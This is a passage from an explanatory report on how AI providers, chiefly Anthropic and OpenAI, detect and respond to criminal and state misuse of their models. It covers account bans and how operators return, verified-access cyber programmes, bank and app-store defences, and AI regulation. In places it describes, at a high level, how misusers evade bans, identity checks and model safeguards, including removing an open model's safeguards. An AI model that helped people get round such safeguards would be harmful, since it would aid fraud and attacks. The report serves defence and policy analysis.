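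Anthropic also gets leads from other organizations. All Eyes on Wagner alerted Anthropic to the radio operation in the Central African Republic. A tip from OpenAI about repeat offenders on its own service led Anthropic to the Kenyan operator who wrote posts in batches of 50.

Investigators then look for connections between accounts. Two of the Chinese surveillance cases shared an exit point on a commercial VPN, a service that hides a user's location. The French agency's 70 news sites ran on shared infrastructure, which tied them to a single Claude account. Iranian propagandists used VPNs and foreign phone numbers but repeatedly named their institutions in conversation.

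A shared VPN is weak evidence by itself that two accounts are connected, because strangers use the same VPNs. Even a correctly linked account can have been used only for harmless work. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a Russian group developing attack drones, and eight of them had been used only for ordinary freelance jobs. In its weapons cases, Anthropic banned every account it could link to a group. These bans make it harder for the group to continue, but an innocent customer could lose their account if the link is mistaken.

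After a ban, the provider can warn victims and send other companies the web addresses and account details it has found. Anthropic contacted victims of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates and told other AI companies that the dating-app studio was using their models. Warning victims works best when the stolen data identifies them. A provider may have no way to reach someone who received a scam message on another service.

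Investigators also use what they learn to improve the filters. After studying the 832 banned accounts, Guru and colleagues reported that Anthropic had extended its classifiers and probes to detect the behaviour of the highest-risk users. It was developing ways to recognise agents that carry out many steps of an attack without human direction. New safeguards on its most capable models block requests for prohibited work such as ransomware development. Guru and colleagues do not measure how much these changes reduced misuse.

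### What a ban achieves

The consultant who built Mali's interception platform lost access to Claude, but the state intelligence service kept the platform, which could recognise a speaker's voice across different SIM cards, flag people who used encryption and infer secret meetings. Because the platform ran on local models, the ban stopped only the consultant's design and programming work with Claude.

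A ban also came too late in Yemen, where a group had used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. By then the group had built simulation tools that worked without Claude and had test-fired one rocket, apparently without success. In both cases, losing access to Claude may have slowed later repairs and improvements, but Anthropic could not observe what happened next.

Other users came back. The operator of the life-science platform regained access within days of the May ban and was soon using ordinary subscriptions under new identities. The person who produced fake news in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

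Bans can still be useful against people who return, if the provider finds them quickly. Suppose an operator needs two days to set up a new account after each ban. The operator loses two days in every 16 (12.5%) if the provider takes 14 days to find each new account, but half the time if the provider takes only two days. Anthropic therefore builds detectors for an operation's habits, such as a fixed format for its requests, which may stay the same when the operator changes name and payment card.

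Faster detection does not help if the user moves to another company's model. OpenAI observed in February 2026 that attackers may use different models at different points in their work. Providers can make such moves harder by sharing information, but they cannot prevent a switch to an open-weight model.

Providers can also go to court. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen API keys to reach its Azure OpenAI service and produce harmful images. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the scheme. Seizing such a site can disrupt all its customers at once, although its operators may rebuild elsewhere.

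### Restricted access

Verified access lets a provider relax its filters for people it has checked. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products with the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

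Anthropic initially allowed only a handful of organisations to use a Mythos-level model because it considered existing safeguards inadequate. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company released the first public version, Fable 5, less than three months later.

OpenAI moved earlier towards verifying large numbers of users. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), the company planned in April to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. By August its programme, Daybreak, had two levels. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders a general model without the usual outer layer of cybersecurity checks, and Daybreak Red gives them models trained specifically for security work.

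According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), users who want access must verify their identity, accept monitoring and restrictions on use, and make legal declarations about their work. Since September, individual users have also needed a hardware security key, a small device that proves who is logging in.

OpenAI tested how often its models would carry out advanced security requests, such as developing a chain of exploits. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% with its normal safeguards and 2.0% through Daybreak Blue. The specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Removing the outer checks through Daybreak Blue therefore made little difference, because Sol's trained refusals still stopped nearly all of these requests. The test covered only advanced requests, so it does not show how much Daybreak Blue helps with everyday defence.

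The specialised model refused less often but was not always more skilled. It did worse than the general model on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes partly to its shorter reports. The general model was also better at turning a browser flaw into a full exploit in a test that limited the number of steps. Access rules that cover only the specialised model could therefore leave much of this ability unrestricted.

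Defenders have already benefited from these systems. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. An attacker could have combined them to escape one of the browser's protective barriers. Google issued a fix after OpenAI reported them. This is good evidence that the model can find serious flaws, but OpenAI's own researchers directed the work, and a small team might achieve less with it.

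In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argued that defenders have limited time to strengthen their systems before advanced hacking abilities become widely available. The following month, OpenAI released *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within limits set by the researcher. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that only a few approved customers could use it at first.

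O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, accepts that restricted access gives defenders a head start but argues that it favours large companies. Those companies depend on open-source software, whose maintainers often lack money for security. The maintainers may have to deal with flaws that other people's AI tools discover, even though they don't have equally good tools themselves.

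Restricted access need not exclude volunteers and independent researchers. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) says that the first participants in its programme included open-source security teams, and individuals can apply to Daybreak. But applying takes time, and a volunteer who works under a pseudonym may not want to prove their identity to an AI company. A security researcher in a country the provider does not serve may be unable to join.

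Identity checks also reveal little about intentions. One attacker linked to ShinyHunters claimed to have earned legitimate rewards for reporting flaws to two companies the attacker had broken into and extorted. That record of paid security work might have made the attacker look trustworthy. Another criminal tricked people into completing genuine identity checks, then took over their verified sessions.

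Approved organisations can also become targets. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days, trying to reach an unreleased Claude model. Every attempt failed, but Anthropic says several groups have sought restricted models through suppliers, testers and trusted-access programmes. Continued monitoring is therefore as important as the initial check.

Only one of the cases Anthropic published in September involved misuse of Fable or Mythos, and that was distillation. This fits Anthropic's claim that the safeguards work, but it is limited evidence because the report covers December 2025 to August 2026, and Fable had been public for less than three of those nine months.

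### Defences outside the provider

Other defences can work whichever model an attacker uses. A mail filter may miss a well-written phishing message, but a hardware security key can stop the attacker from signing in with only a stolen password. Google said in 2018 that it had found no case of an employee's work account being successfully phished since it began requiring such keys in early 2017, but that result comes from one technically skilled company, with more than 85,000 employees. A key may not help if an attacker persuades someone to approve access through a genuine sign-in page, as the Russian espionage group often did.

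App stores can stop listing a fraudulent service even if its developer has access to several models. But the dating-app studio built its apps so that they could change what they displayed during a store's review and hide the pages that sent payments to outside companies. Anthropic gave Apple and Google details that they could not easily have learned from the apps alone.

Banks can intervene even after a scammer has deceived a customer. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to tell customers whether a recipient's name matches the account before they send a transfer. This check can expose a fake law firm that collects money through someone else's account, though a victim who trusts the scammer may ignore the warning.

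Acting quickly matters once a victim has sent money. In 2023 the FBI's recovery team acted on 3,008 incidents involving $758 million and got banks to freeze $538 million, or 71%. That rate covers only cases in which the team could still try to stop a transfer, not fraud in general. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most victims of bank-transfer fraud up to £85,000, which gives the firms a financial reason to stop suspicious payments. The rule does not cover cryptocurrency payments, which many investment scammers prefer.

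AI can also shorten the time that software remains vulnerable by finding flaws, but those flaws still have to be fixed. OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber found more than 400 flaws in one operating system's kernel (its central part) that could give an intruder greater control. If each flaw took two hours to check and fix, the work would fill at least 20 forty-hour weeks. Customers then have to install the fixes quickly, because attackers can study them, as the automated Russian-speaking operation did in November.

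### Criminal liability

Existing criminal law applies to people who use chatbots to commit crimes. Someone who obtains money by deception commits fraud whether a person or a model wrote the message. American prosecutors can use the wire fraud statute and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and British prosecutors can use the Fraud Act 2006 and the Computer Misuse Act 1990.

Some countries also punish the creation of malware. In October 2024 a Tokyo court gave a man a suspended three-year sentence for creating malware with the help of generative AI. Such laws are much less useful when the attacker lives in a country that will not cooperate, or works for its government.

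Providing a service that criminals use does not automatically make a company their accomplice. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist group's attack by offering services that the group used. An AI company could make a similar argument about its chatbot. A victim might reply that the chatbot wrote the harmful material itself, so the company was more directly involved than a social media company would be.

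Since January 2026, Texas law has prohibited anyone from developing or deploying an AI system with the aim of encouraging crime. Because the ban depends on intent, it could cover the seller of a criminal chatbot but would be harder to apply to a provider whose customers evade its filters.

### Duties on AI developers

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, and extra duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk when training uses more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must test them, including against deliberate attack, and must reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

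A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply with the Act. Its safety chapter requires signatories to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies that do not sign must still comply with the Act.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. New York's RAISE Act was signed in December 2025 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The three sets of rules give developers different deadlines for reporting incidents.

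| Rules | Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
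| New York, from 2027 | Safety incident | 72 hours |

California's law leaves out most of the misuse that providers have described. Its definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. All the AI-related losses reported to the FBI for 2025 totaled $893 million. For cyberattacks, the definition also requires the model to have acted without meaningful human oversight, so an extortion campaign directed by a person would usually fall outside it.

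These laws mainly protect the public through reports and penalties, which do not compensate fraud victims. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People will be able to claim for injury, damaged property or destroyed personal files caused by a defective product, but not for money they sent to a scammer. Data protection law allows separate claims when a company has mishandled personal information.

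The AI Act exempts developers of open-weight models from certain documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. The new liability rules exclude free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

Someone who removes an open model's safeguards may not take on its developer's duties. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a person who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's responsibilities only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing safeguards usually takes far less. The person can still be prosecuted for using the altered model in a crime, but the original developer may never learn of an incident that it would have to report.
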